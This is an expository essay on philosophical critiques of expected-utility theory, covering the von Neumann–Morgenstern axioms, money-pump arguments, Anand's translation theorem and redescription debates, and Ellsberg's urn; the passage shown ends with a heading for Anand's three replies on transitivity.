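# Rational Choice Under Risk: Philosophical Critiques of Expected-Utility Theory

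## Expected-utility theory and the axioms it rests on

Expected-utility theory is an account of how a rational agent chooses between options with uncertain outcomes. The agent assigns each possible outcome a numerical utility, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, adds up the products for each option, and chooses the option with the highest total. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), this is the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, which is a matter of taking good means to one's ends, whatever they are. The case for the theory rests on a few axioms about preference, and critics have attacked each of them. Paul Anand's *Foundations of Rational Choice Under Risk* (1993) is among the fullest arguments that a rational agent need not obey these axioms.

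### Outcomes, lotteries and preferences

Suppose someone can choose between $500 for certain and a gamble that pays $1,000 with probability 0.7 and nothing otherwise. The sums of money are the outcomes. In decision theory, a lottery is any option that yields each of its possible outcomes with a known probability. The gamble is a lottery, and so is the sure $500, which has a single outcome with probability 1.

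The oldest rule for such choices is to take the option with the highest average winnings. Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, traces it to letters between Blaise Pascal and Pierre Fermat about how to divide the stakes of an interrupted game. The rule favors the gamble, worth $700 on average, over the sure $500, yet many people would take the $500 and do not seem foolish. The rule also puts absurd values on some gambles. A lottery that pays $1 with probability 1/2, $2 with probability 1/4, $4 with probability 1/8 and so on has infinite average winnings, since each term adds 50 cents, but hardly anyone would pay much for a ticket. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed averaging the satisfaction that money brings instead. He took satisfaction to grow with the logarithm of a person's total wealth, so each extra dollar adds less than the one before. This gives the lottery a finite value, but it assumes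 that everyone gets the same satisfaction from the same wealth, and it does not cover outcomes other than money.

The modern theory, which the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944, begins from preferences instead. A ≽ B means that the agent finds A at least as good as B. The agent strictly prefers A to B, written A ≻ B, when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not. It is indifferent, written A ~ B, when both hold. Indifference is therefore a judgement that the two options are equally good, so an agent with no view about A and B is not indifferent between them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers take preference to be a judgement that explains what people choose. Many economists have taken it to be merely a summary of those choices.

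### The four axioms

The axioms concern mixtures of lotteries. The mixture pA + (1 − p)C is the lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise, where A and C may themselves be lotteries. The probability of each outcome in the mixture is the weighted average of its probabilities in A and C. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li 2025), a version of the theory written for a computer proof-checker, gives an example with three outcomes. Mixing lotteries with probabilities (0.7, 0.3, 0) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) in the proportion 0.6 to 0.4 produces the lottery (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

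| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. | A ≽ B or B ≽ A |
| Transitivity | An agent that finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, finds A at least as good as C. | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C |
| Independence | Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which one the agent prefers. | For any C and any p with 0 < p ≤ 1: A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C |
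| Continuity | If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is better than B and another is worse than B. | If A ≻ B ≻ C, there are p and q strictly between 0 and 1 such that pA + (1 − p)C ≻ B ≻ qA + (1 − q)C |

If an agent's preferences are complete and transitive, it can rank its options from worst to best, with ties but no gaps or loops. For a finite set of options, this is enough to give a weak kind of utility function, in which better options get higher numbers. Only the order of these numbers matters, so their averages are meaningless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, which averages 3, and an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5, which averages 2.5. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps the outcomes in the same order but raises the second average to 5, above the first.

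Independence and continuity supply what is missing. The idea behind independence is that a choice between two lotteries should not depend on what they have in common, because if C turns up, it turns up whichever lottery was chosen. Independence is probably the most disputed of the four axioms, chiefly because many people violate it in a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais and see nothing wrong with having done so.

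Continuity excludes outcomes so good or so bad that no probability, however small, could offset them. Its restriction to strict preferences matters, because Li's version, which also covers ties between A and B, conflicts with independence for any agent that has a strict preference at all. It requires some mixture of A with the worse option C to be better than B, even when B is exactly as good as A. A proof-checker does not catch this kind of mistake, because it verifies only that the conclusions follow from the axioms, not whether any interesting preferences satisfy them.

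### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Take a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them. An agent's preferences over these lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, giving each outcome a real number, such that for any lotteries L and M

L ≽ M if and only if EU(L) ≥ EU(M), where EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that L assigns to the outcomes x₁ to xₙ. This result is a representation theorem, which shows that any preferences obeying certain axioms can be described as maximising some quantity.

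To prove it, we build the function u. Completeness and transitivity guarantee a best and a worst outcome, here $1,000 and nothing. We assign the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0.

Next, independence implies that if two lotteries have only the best and worst outcomes as prizes, the agent must prefer the one with the higher chance of the best. For example, a 0.8 chance of $1,000 and a 0.7 chance of $1,000 can be lined up so that they have the same prize over nine-tenths of the probability. Over the remaining tenth, the first lottery pays $1,000 and the second pays nothing. Since the agent prefers $1,000 to nothing, it prefers the 0.8 chance.

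The sure $500 lies somewhere between. As the chance of $1,000 rises from 0 to 1, the agent switches at some point from preferring the $500 to preferring the lottery. At that point it strictly prefers neither. If it strictly preferred the lottery there, then by continuity a slightly smaller chance of $1,000 would also beat the $500, and the switch would have to come lower down. The same reasoning in the other direction rules out a strict preference for the $500. By completeness, the agent must then be indifferent between the two. If the switch comes at 0.7, the utility of $500 is 0.7.

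Any other lottery now reduces to a chance of the best outcome. Suppose a lottery pays $500 with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise. By independence, the agent is indifferent between this lottery and one that replaces the $500 with a 0.7 chance of $1,000. The new lottery has two stages and an overall 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 chance of winning $1,000, and the theory counts it as the same option as a single draw with those odds. The original lottery's expected utility is also 0.42 (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0), while a plain 0.4 chance of $1,000 has an expected utility of 0.40. Because the agent prefers a 0.42 chance of the best outcome to a 0.40 chance, transitivity requires it to prefer the 0.6 chance of $500 to the 0.4 chance of $1,000, even though the average winnings are $300 for the first and $400 for the second. This preference follows from the axioms and the agent's earlier answer about the $500,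 without the agent ever comparing the two lotteries directly.

The choice of 1 and 0 for the best and worst outcomes was arbitrary. If the best outcome had received 5 and the worst 1, the $500 would have received 3.8, still seven-tenths of the way up, and the ranking of lotteries would have been the same. In general, if the expected value of u represents the preferences, so does the expected value of au + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function represents them in this way. Utility is therefore unique up to scale and zero point, much as temperature is. Comparisons of differences survive a change of scale, so the step from nothing to $500 is always 7/3 times the step from $500 to $1,000. Absolute levels and comparisons between people do not survive it. Two people may both assign 0.7 to the middle outcome even if the top outcome is, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's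 contrast, a dream come true for one and the best of a bad lot for the other.

### Savage and subjective probability

So far the agent has known the probabilities, which decision theorists call choice under risk; when the agent doesn't know them, the choice is under uncertainty. The statistician Leonard Savage extended the theory to uncertainty in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). His options are acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. In his example, which Buchak repeats, a cook is deciding whether to break a sixth egg into an omelette. Breaking it yields a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and a ruined one if it is rotten. Savage infers the cook's probabilities from her preferences between bets. Someone who would rather bet on heads than on tails for the same prize evidently thinks heads more likely, provided that the value of the prize does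 not depend on how the coin lands and that a different prize would not reverse the choice. Savage includes axioms that guarantee both conditions. From preferences that satisfy all his axioms, he derives a single probability function over states and a utility function unique up to scale and zero point. The agent ranks acts by the expected utility these two functions give.

Savage's sure-thing principle plays the role here that independence plays for lotteries. It requires that an agent's preference between two acts depend only on the states in which their outcomes differ. Suppose act f yields X if event E happens and Z if it does not, while act g yields Y if E happens and Z if it does not. If the agent finds g at least as good as f, they must still do so when any other outcome W replaces Z in both acts.

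### Describing choice and prescribing it

Expected-utility theory can be read descriptively, as a psychological theory of how people choose, or normatively, as a theory of how they ought to choose. A cautious descriptive theorist holds only that one can describe people as maximising expected utility. A bolder one, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* explains, adds that people really have the degrees of belief and desires the theory attributes to them, and that these determine their preferences.

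The descriptive reading has fared badly in experiments. *Rejecting Representationalism*, by the philosophers Meacham and Weisberg, surveys studies, including some by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which people reliably break the axioms. Meacham and Weisberg judge that psychology now has better models, though they acknowledge that some still defend the theory. These violations don't refute the normative reading, because people can fail to choose as they should, just as they can make mistakes in addition.

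The axioms also play different roles under the two readings. As Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2019) stress in *What are axiomatizations good for?*, a representation theorem is an equivalence. It therefore cannot make a theory fit the data any better: if the choices of 78% of people are consistent with maximising utility, those choices are also consistent with the axioms. In normative argument, however, the axioms can persuade, since people who would resist advice to maximise a function may well agree that their preferences should be transitive.

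### From representation to obligation

Meacham and Weisberg point out that a common normative argument for expected-utility theory is invalid. The argument is that preferences ought to satisfy the axioms, and anyone whose preferences satisfy them maximises expected utility, so one ought to maximise expected utility. But the theorem establishes only that such an agent can be represented as a maximiser, just as a bank machine can be represented as a human teller without being one. In their example, Jones wants nothing more than to drink the glass of whisky in front of him, but he pours it down the sink. As long as his behaviour matches that of some possible maximiser, in this case a puritanical one, the theorem gives no grounds for criticising him.

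The argument also needs the premise that the utilities and probabilities in the representation are the agent's actual desires and beliefs. Meacham and Weisberg think this premise fails both as an empirical claim and as a definition. They argue that the empirical claim is unsupported, because real people do not satisfy the axioms and several different psychologies could produce the same preferences. If the premise instead defines "utility" and "degree of belief", it makes the conclusion trivial, since anyone who has utilities in that sense automatically maximises their expectation. Von Neumann and Morgenstern acknowledged that they had practically defined utility as the thing whose expectation it is legitimate to calculate.

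A defender may make the weaker claim that one ought to choose *as if* one were maximising. Meacham and Weisberg answer that choosing this way amounts to satisfying the axioms, which was already the premise, so the theorem justifies nothing. They are right, but the theorem still shows what an agent who accepts the axioms is committed to, as with the 0.42 and the 0.40 above. For Buchak, the meaning of the advice depends on what one takes utility to be. If utility is real strength of desire, "maximise" can be advice about fitting preferences to desires. If it is a convenient summary of preferences, the only sensible form of the advice is to obey the axioms.

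The economist Manski (2008), in *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge*, reaches a similar view by considering practical advice. He calls such theorems "interpretative rather than prescriptive" because they concern an agent that has already ranked every option and so knows what it would choose. They can guide only someone who finds the axioms compelling, and no theorem shows that anyone should. Savage asked his readers to consider how they would react on noticing that they had violated an axiom. The economist David Kreps told students that they must first decide they want to obey the axioms.

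Manski examined his own intuitions and found little support for the axioms. A farmer choosing a crop wants to do well with this field this year, and has no evident interest in being consistent across choices she will never face. Manski would rule out only dominated options. An option is dominated if another does at least as well in every state and better in some, or, where she knows the probabilities, if another gives at least as good a chance of exceeding every level of welfare and a better chance for some level. Maximising expected utility is one acceptable way to choose among the remaining options, and picking the one with the highest median is another. This is a strong reply to anyone who values consistency for its own sake, but it does not address the claim that inconsistent preferences will leave the farmer worse off in choices she does face.

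### Money pumps

Arguments for that claim usually use a money pump, a sequence of trades that the agent's preferences permit at every step but that leaves the agent with something worse than it could have kept. The simplest kind relies on circular preferences. For example, someone starts with A, swaps it for B, swaps B for C, and then pays a dollar to exchange C for A. They end up with A again and a dollar less.

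Every such argument starts from preferences that violate some axiom and adds an assumption about how the agent acts on them, typically that it accepts any trade for something it likes at least as much. A sequence of offers then leads the agent to an outcome that is bad by its own standards. The conclusion is that an agent that can end up there is irrational. A critic can dispute any of these steps. Defenders are not usually concerned with actual swindlers. On the interpretation that Buchak reports, the loss is a symptom of an internal defect. The agent approves of each trade individually but disapproves of the package, although the package consists only of those trades.

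Manski objects to the assumption about action. In a story from the economist Ken Binmore, Pandora pays a penny to trade her apple for an orange, another to trade the orange for a fig, and a third to get the apple back, and she repeats this until she is broke. Manski remarks that Pandora neither remembers the last trade nor expects the next one. A person who knew which offers were coming would treat the whole series as a single choice and would have no reason to pay to end up with the apple she started with. This objection defeats Binmore's version of the story, but other money pumps might still work on an agent with foresight. Whether any do has to be settled separately for each axiom.

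## Anand's account of rational choice and the description of options

Anand criticizes subjective expected utility theory, the version in which the probabilities are the agent's own degrees of belief, as they are for Savage. According to the publisher's description of the 1995 edition of his *Foundations of Rational Choice Under Risk*, he argues that the theory is false as an account of how people choose and that, as a norm, it imposes unnecessary constraints on rational agents. The publisher's description of the 1993 edition has a more cautious form of the normative claim, that nobody can show the axioms to be principles a rational person would never want to violate. The difference matters because refuting every known argument for an axiom does not show that rational agents may ignore it, since a better argument could still turn up. Anand mostly works by refutation. *The Philosophy of Intransitive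 Preference* (Anand 1993), for example, concentrates on the logic of the arguments for making transitivity compulsory.

The book opens with chapters on utility theory, the experimental evidence, and the aims and evaluation of theories. Anand then takes up the axioms, starting with a chapter called "In praise of intransitive preference" and moving on to independence, then completeness and continuity. The last two chapters cover the interpretation of axiomatic theories and choice under uncertainty, for which he offers his own axiomatic theory. He had discussed much of this material in papers from 1987, 1990 and 1991. Mark Machina (1995) reviewed the book in the *Journal of Economic Literature* and Robert Sugden (1996) reviewed it in *Utilitas*. Both were economists who had worked on alternatives to expected utility.

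### Four defences of a falsified theory

By 1993, experimenters had been finding violations of the axioms for decades. In a chapter of *The Economics of Rationality* (ed. Bill Gerrard, 1993), Anand asks why economists kept the theory anyway and criticises four ways they protected it.

Some people defended expected-utility theory by saying that facts cannot displace a theory and only another theory can. Anand finds this strange from people who claim to be doing empirical science. More general theories of utility now exist anyway, so the excuse should have lost its appeal.

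Others counted only systematic violations, meaning those that lean in one direction. Anand answers with an imaginary experiment on preference reversal, which occurs when people choose one bet over another but put a higher price on the bet they turned down. Suppose that in 99 answers people choose the bet with a large prize but put a higher price on the bet with a good chance of winning, in another 99 they do the opposite, and in only one do choice and price agree. The errors balance, so they are not systematic, yet the theory is wrong about 198 of the 199 answers. He adds that real violations are numerous and systematic.

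A subtler defence is to accept the experimental results but deny that they violate any axiom, on the grounds that the subjects were not choosing between the options the experimenter wrote down. In Anand's example, getting two theatre tickets when the other prize was a booby prize is not the same as getting them instead of a fortnight on a Pacific island. This defence is called redescription, and it involves specifying options or outcomes more finely so that an apparent violation of an axiom disappears.

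Finally, defenders of expected-utility theory can treat it as normative, in which case no behaviour counts as evidence against it. Anand responds by disputing the arguments for the axioms themselves. For instance, Anand argues that people with intransitive preferences can escape money pumps by not acting on those preferences in a series of trades.

Anand argues that the theory survived because economists who favoured mathematics stood to gain from it. He models the early stage as a zero-sum contest for posts and journal space. If m mathematical economists take a benefit a from n others, each winner gains a/m and each loser loses a/n. With m much smaller than n, each winner had far more reason to push for the theory than each loser had to resist it. This may help to explain why a profession adopts a theory, but it has no bearing on whether the axioms are sound. Redescribing the options is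 a more serious matter, because if it works, no choices violate the axioms.

### The translation theorem

Anand replies to redescription with a result he proved in 1990 and calls the translation theorem. By this theorem, any intransitive behaviour can be described so that it satisfies transitivity, and any transitive behaviour can be described so that it does not.

Suppose that the winner of a raffle chooses between prizes two at a time. She takes theatre tickets (A) over a restaurant meal (B), the meal over a weekend by the sea (C), and the weekend over the tickets. Her choices go in a circle:

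A ≻ B, B ≻ C, C ≻ A.

When she turned down the tickets, however, taking them would have meant giving up the weekend. We can call the tickets A* in that case and A when the alternative is the meal. Her choices then fit a single transitive ranking, A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A*. Relabelling can make any set of choices transitive. If we label each option with everything else on offer, and with the date in case she faces the same pair twice, no option appears in two choices, so her choices can't form a cycle.

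The converse is harder to establish. Suppose that she takes A over B, B over C, and A over C. Adding detail to the descriptions cannot turn these choices into a circle. If it could, the circle would remain when we removed the detail, but there is no circle under the original labels. Finer labels can at most leave some options uncompared. If we again write A* for the tickets when the weekend is the alternative, then she has chosen A over B and B over C, but she has never chosen between A and C. A strict reader might count the missing preference as a breach of transitivity, but she has not chosen C over A.

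To get a real circle of preferences, we have to remove detail or switch labels. For example, a man chooses a large apple over an orange, an orange over a pear, and a pear over a small apple. If we record only the kind of fruit, he prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears, and pears to apples. This method needs four options. With only three, merging the best and the worst produces a contradiction, in which he prefers apples to oranges and oranges to apples. Three options form a three-step circle only if a label changes its meaning between choices, for instance if we swap the names A and C in the last choice alone.

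The theorem is therefore less symmetrical than it looks. We made the raffle winner's choices transitive by noticing that she would have given up a weekend in one case and a meal in the other, whereas making transitive choices look intransitive requires ignoring a difference or misusing a word. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, remark that defenders of redescription seem to have considered only finer descriptions, never coarser ones. The fruit example still has some practical relevance, because every experimenter records choices under a description that leaves something out, so an apparent violation may come from the record. Anand's main conclusion is still correct, in that whether someone has violated transitivity depends on the conventions we use to describe what they chose.

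### Anand's dilemma

The theorem leads to a dilemma about choice primitives, Anand's term for the basic objects that the preference relation ranks under a fixed description. If the theorist lets the description include whatever matters to the agent, the axioms rule out no behaviour, since the theorist can always suppose that an offending choice depended on something the old description omitted. If the theorist fixes the descriptions before anyone chooses, people can violate the axioms, but the theorist must explain why it is irrational to respond to something the descriptions leave out. For example, if theatre tickets count as the same prize whatever the winner gives up for them, the theorist must explain why the winner should not care about the weekend. Transitivity cannot provide that explanation, because it applies only once we have settled what the options are.

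Other decision theorists had seen the first danger. Baccelli and Mongin quote Howard Raiffa, who complained in 1968 that when we attach feelings to a prize of zero, "no longer is zero the same as zero". They also cite Amos Tversky, who warned in 1975 that unconstrained redescription leaves the theory empty both as a description of choice and as a norm.

Redescription also weakens the money pump. Suppose the raffle winner trades her tickets for the weekend, then the weekend for the meal, and pays a dollar to get the tickets back. Under the finer labels, refusing the first trade would have left her with A*, whereas she now holds A. If she thinks A is better than A* by more than a dollar, she has lost nothing by her own standards. To call her irrational, a defender of transitivity must insist that the tickets are the same prize in both cases, but a defender who has used redescription to rescue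 the axiom has already denied this.

The economist Amartya Sen devised two cases in which a finer description of the options seems plainly right. In the first, a guest offered three slices of cake takes the middle one, but when offered only the small and middle slices, she takes the small one. Her choices violate a condition even more basic than transitivity. This condition, the contraction property, requires that an option picked from a larger set also be picked from any smaller set that contains it. No fixed preference relation over the slices, transitive or not, can therefore account for both choices. Yet the guest is only being polite by taking the second-largest slice each time. In the second case, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea rather than stay at home, but stays at home on learning that the acquaintance is also offering cocaine.

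Sen's examples are cases of menu-dependence, in which the set of available options affects what choosing one of them means. Which slice a polite guest may take depends on the other slices on the plate, and the person invited to tea learns something about the host from the other options offered. We can easily redescribe both cases, as a choice between "the largest slice" and "the next largest", or between tea in a house where people take cocaine and tea in a house where they do not. Sen instead concluded that rationality involves more than satisfying purely formal conditions on choice.

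### Deciding which differences count

The philosopher John Broome, whom Baccelli and Mongin quote, proposes a rule for redescription under which two outcomes count as distinct when some difference between them "makes it rational" to prefer one, and as the same otherwise. Rationality requires indifference between outcomes that count as the same. The raffle winner could not, for example, escape a charge of inconsistency by distinguishing tickets in a white envelope from the same tickets in a brown one. With this requirement, the axioms again exclude some preferences. The raffle winner's preferences are circular, and so violate transitivity, unless giving up a weekend is a good reason to value the tickets less.

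Broome thus takes the second way out of Anand's dilemma. This requires him to have a view about which preferences are reasonable, which the four axioms do not provide, and to give up the idea that rationality is purely instrumental.

Baccelli and Mongin think that "makes it rational" could mean two things. On a demanding reading, we would have to ask whether politeness was appropriate at that table, and perhaps what justifies politeness as a social institution. Decision theorists seldom ask such questions. On an undemanding reading, the guest's choices need only make sense if we suppose she wished to be polite. But this reading allows much of what the rule was meant to exclude. It also invites an objection from the philosopher James Dreier, who argues that someone's choices are not shown to be rational just because an unusual preference would make them so. The person may not have that preference,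 just as the guest may have taken the small slice on a whim.

A natural repair is to describe the options by the agent's actual motives. If the raffle winner was thinking of the weekend when she refused the tickets, then A and A* were different prizes for her. Otherwise they were the same. Her motives don't depend on whether a theorist wants to save transitivity, so the description is no longer arbitrary. The theory isn't empty either, because some people who choose in circles will have had no such motive. But we can no longer judge people by their choices alone. We have to investigate their motives case by case, and they may invent their reasons afterwards.

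Dreier proposes asking people whether they distinguish the outcomes. Baccelli and Mongin expect this to work for cake and tea but not for harder cases. Someone may say that she avoided a gamble because she would have regretted losing, but we still would not know which outcomes she regards as different. We also need to know how she ranks the outcomes she does distinguish, since a guest can know what politeness recommends and ignore it. Even so, Baccelli and Mongin prefer a rule based on the agent's actual preferences to Broome's rule.

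Baccelli and Mongin's own standard is stricter. They argue that a good redescription should let us derive the puzzling choice from the axiom and the agent's other preferences. The labels "largest" and "next largest" meet this standard for the cake, since the polite guest takes the next largest slice from both plates, as the contraction property requires, but they suit only a narrow class of choices. Most redescriptions achieve much less. For example, if we describe each slice together with what it leaves on the plate, the two menus share no options, and the contraction property holds only because it has nothing to apply to. Baccelli and Mongin compare this with a scientist who dismisses a failed experiment by saying that the conditions of the law were not met, which may be true but leaves the result unexplained.

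They therefore develop each redescription with the tools of formal decision theory. For the tea example, they use a model by the economist Walter Bossert. When the invitation is only for tea, the person does not know what kind of house it is, so "going for tea" stands for two possible outcomes. She ranks tea in a respectable house above staying at home, and staying at home above tea in a house with cocaine. She accepts the invitation when she does not know which kind of house it is, and declines once the offer of cocaine tells her. One ranking now explains both choices, although the contraction property still does not apply. This approach is less successful with the pair of choices that Allais devised. Theories of regret that keep Savage's sure-thing principle do not account for those choices, and a theory of disappointment that does account for them violates the principle.

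### Outcomes that include what might have been

A theorist can also adopt a rich description and fix it in advance. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, do this for counterfactual utility, which depends on both what happened after a decision and what would have happened under the alternatives. For instance, a doctor who puts avoiding harm first may think it worse to kill a patient with an experimental drug than to withhold the drug from a patient it would have saved.

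Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil had objected to such utilities with an example from Russian roulette, in which one option gives a 5/6 chance of survival and the other a 6/7 chance. The utility function assigns value to an option only when it saves a life that the other would have lost, and it assigns the 6/7 option half as much value for this as the 5/6 option. If the two outcomes are independent, the 5/6 option saves such a life with probability 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42, and the 6/7 option does so with probability 6/7 × 1/6 = 6/42, which is halved to 3/42. The rule therefore selects the 5/6 option, although it has the lower chance of survival. Gelman and Mikhaeil concluded that such utilities violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and can lead to nonsensical recommendations.

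Koch and colleagues reply that a choice based on the same numbers looks reasonable in other settings. Suppose a judge can release people before trial or impose cash bail, and that 5/6 of them would avoid rearrest if released and 6/7 would under bail. On the same assumption of independence, bail prevents rearrest for about 14% and causes it for about 12%. A judge who cares more about the harm done by coercion than about the crimes it prevents may choose release, even though it leads to more rearrests on average.

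They also prove that counterfactual utility satisfies all the axioms if the preferences range over the full list of potential outcomes, including those that did not come about. If the preferences range only over what actually happened, the same utilities can violate the axioms. Transitivity can fail when the unrealized outcomes depend on the menu of options, as in theories of regret. Transitivity always holds under another way of translating the preferences into rankings of actual outcomes, one that Koch and colleagues call context-dependent.

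Anand was therefore right that an agent can satisfy the axioms under one description and violate them under another. But a rich description does not have to make the axioms empty. On the larger space of outcomes, independence still excludes some ways of evaluating decisions, generally including one that Gelman and Mikhaeil proposed, which averages over chance outcomes before evaluating the decision. The agent must, however, rank far more policies than it could ever choose between. Some of these policies treat patients according to what would happen to them both with the drug and without it, and nobody can observe both. Anand's complaint that redescription strips the theory of behavioural content still applies in a weaker form, because many of these preferences could not be tested by watching what the agent does.

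### Rationality as a relation between preferences and behaviour

According to the publisher's description of the 1993 edition, Anand holds that rationality concerns the relation between an agent's preferences and what the agent does. He concludes that it is not a property of behaviour. In *The Nature of Rational Choice and The Foundations of Statistics* (Anand 1991), he says his results corroborate Sen's.

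Sen's cake example illustrates this. Two guests each take the medium slice when offered three and the smaller one when offered two. One wants to be polite, while the other wants only to get as much cake as possible. The polite guest acts on her preferences and the greedy one acts against his, although their observable behaviour is the same. Meacham and Weisberg make a similar point with Jones, who pours away the whisky he longs to drink. His behaviour satisfies the axioms even though it defeats his only desire.

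Anyone who defends transitivity by appealing to motives has already accepted much of this, because they judge whether the raffle winner is rational partly by what she was thinking about. The remaining dispute is whether the preferences themselves must satisfy the axioms. Suppose that the winner rejects every finer description we offer, insists that each ticket is the same prize throughout, and still prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If rationality is only a fit between preferences and behaviour, she is rational as long as she acts on those preferences. A defender of transitivity will say that the preferences are at fault. Anand's account of rationality does not answer that objection, so he needs his separate arguments against transitivity.

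The economist John Hey reaches a similar position in another chapter of Gerrard's volume. He argues that economists who give advice must first ask people what their objective is, and that no well-defined objective is more rational than another. Hey maximises expected utility himself, but he compares this to his taste for beer. He cannot show that people who drink gin and tonic are mistaken, or that people who choose so as to avoid regret are. His one condition is that the objective be well defined, which excludes preferring one gamble to a second and also the second to the first.

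### Risk, uncertainty and Ellsberg's urn

In Savage's theory, an agent who does not know the probabilities supplies its own and uses them as if they were known. Anand wants to restore the distinction between risk and uncertainty, in what his publisher calls a Keynesian sense. In the 1991 paper, he disputes the claim that Savage's theory models the beliefs of all rational agents. He discusses models in which belief has two dimensions instead of one and proposes conditions under which uncertainty-averse choices can count as rational.

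Daniel Ellsberg published the best-known case for such aversion in 1961. In the simplified version that Baccelli and Mongin use, an urn contains three balls. One is red, and each of the other two is either black or yellow, in unknown proportions. You first choose between a bet that pays $100 if a ball drawn from the urn is red and a bet that pays $100 if it is black. You then choose between bets on "red or yellow" and "black or yellow", for the same prize.

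Ellsberg would bet on red in the first choice and on "black or yellow" in the second. No single set of probabilities fits both preferences. The first implies that

P(red) > P(black),

and the second that

P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow).

Subtracting P(yellow) from both sides gives P(black) > P(red), which contradicts the first inequality. The choices also violate Savage's sure-thing principle, because the two pairs of bets differ only in what a yellow ball pays, and within each pair it pays the same on either bet.

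Ellsberg explains that he prefers bets whose chances he knows. The chance of red is exactly 1/3, while the chance of black could be 0, 1/3 or 2/3. The chance of "black or yellow" is exactly 2/3, while that of "red or yellow" could be 1/3, 2/3 or 1. A defender of Savage can answer that we have no more reason to expect black than yellow, so each should have a probability of 1/3, and the options in each choice are equally good. But this assumes that one number can represent everything relevant about a belief, which Anand denies. A second dimension of belief could record how well the agent knows the odds.

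Redescription does better here than it did with Allais's choices. Using an approach from work by several economists, Baccelli and Mongin separate uncertainty about what is in the urn from uncertainty about which ball comes out. If we number the balls so that ball 1 is red and balls 2 and 3 can each be black or yellow, the urn has four possible compositions. To keep the sums simple, we can assume the agent thinks all four are equally likely and each ball is equally likely to come out. The table gives the chance of winning each bet.

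| Colours of balls 1, 2 and 3 | Red | Black | Red or yellow | Black or yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, black, black | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Red, black, yellow | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Red, yellow, black | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Red, yellow, yellow | 1/3 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Average chance | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Average of the square roots | 0.577 | 0.493 | 0.803 | 0.816 |

An agent who judges bets by their average chance of winning is indifferent within each pair. Now suppose the agent takes the square root of each chance before averaging. Square roots grow more slowly as the chance rises, so the good compositions do not make up for the bad ones, and a bet whose chance varies scores lower than a bet with the same average chance in every composition. The agent now makes Ellsberg's choices, preferring red to black (0.577 to 0.493) and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" (0.816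 to 0.803).

Baccelli and Mongin judge that, of the redescriptions they examine, this one comes closest to meeting their standard, because Ellsberg's choices follow from the theory. It redescribes the states of the world and leaves the outcomes as sums of money. But it only partly preserves the sure-thing principle, which it was supposed to protect. The principle holds for the draw and for the composition of the urn separately, but fails for the two combined. The agent also must not merge the two stages into a single chance of winning, which is how von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory treats two-stage lotteries. The agent in this model therefore treats uncertainty about the odds differently from uncertainty about the draw, much as Anand thought a rational agent could.

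## Transitivity

Anyone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A violates transitivity, and no utility function can describe their preferences, because it would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A). The best-known argument against such cyclic preferences is the money pump. Transitivity also rules out milder patterns, such as being indifferent between A and B and between B and C while preferring A to C. Mongin (2012) points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that the classic pump does not apply to these patterns.

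### A pump that costs $60

*Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* (Levy 2014) traces the money-pump argument to a 1955 paper by Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) retells their example with a corrupt dean. A scholar can have one of three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) or an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). He prefers A to B and B to C, because each time he gains a rank for only $500. But he prefers C to A, because $1,000 is too much to give up for prestige.

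He starts with A. The dean charges him $20 to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. He now has his original contract but is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the same trades.

For this to work, the scholar must judge each trade as if it were his last, and he must like each new contract enough to pay $20 for it. Gustafsson thinks a smaller fee would do, since anyone who prefers one thing to another should be willing to pay some amount, however tiny, to get it. Finally, the loss has to show that something is wrong with the scholar's preferences. Gustafsson holds that it is irrational to pay knowingly for something you could have kept for free. He includes "knowingly" because a person can lose money to someone better informed without being irrational.

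Manski's objection to the story of Pandora applies here too, because the scholar does not know which offers are coming. Suppose instead that the dean announces all three in advance. The scholar can see that if he ever holds B, he will pay to get A back. Accepting B would therefore leave him with A and $60 poorer, whereas stopping at C would leave him only $20 poorer, with a contract he prefers to A. So he buys C and refuses the next trade, and nobody has exploited him.

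### Anand's three replies

In his 1993 essay, Anand tried to refute three defences of transitivity, including the money pump. *What to make of intransitive preferences?* (Veit, 2024) describes all three.

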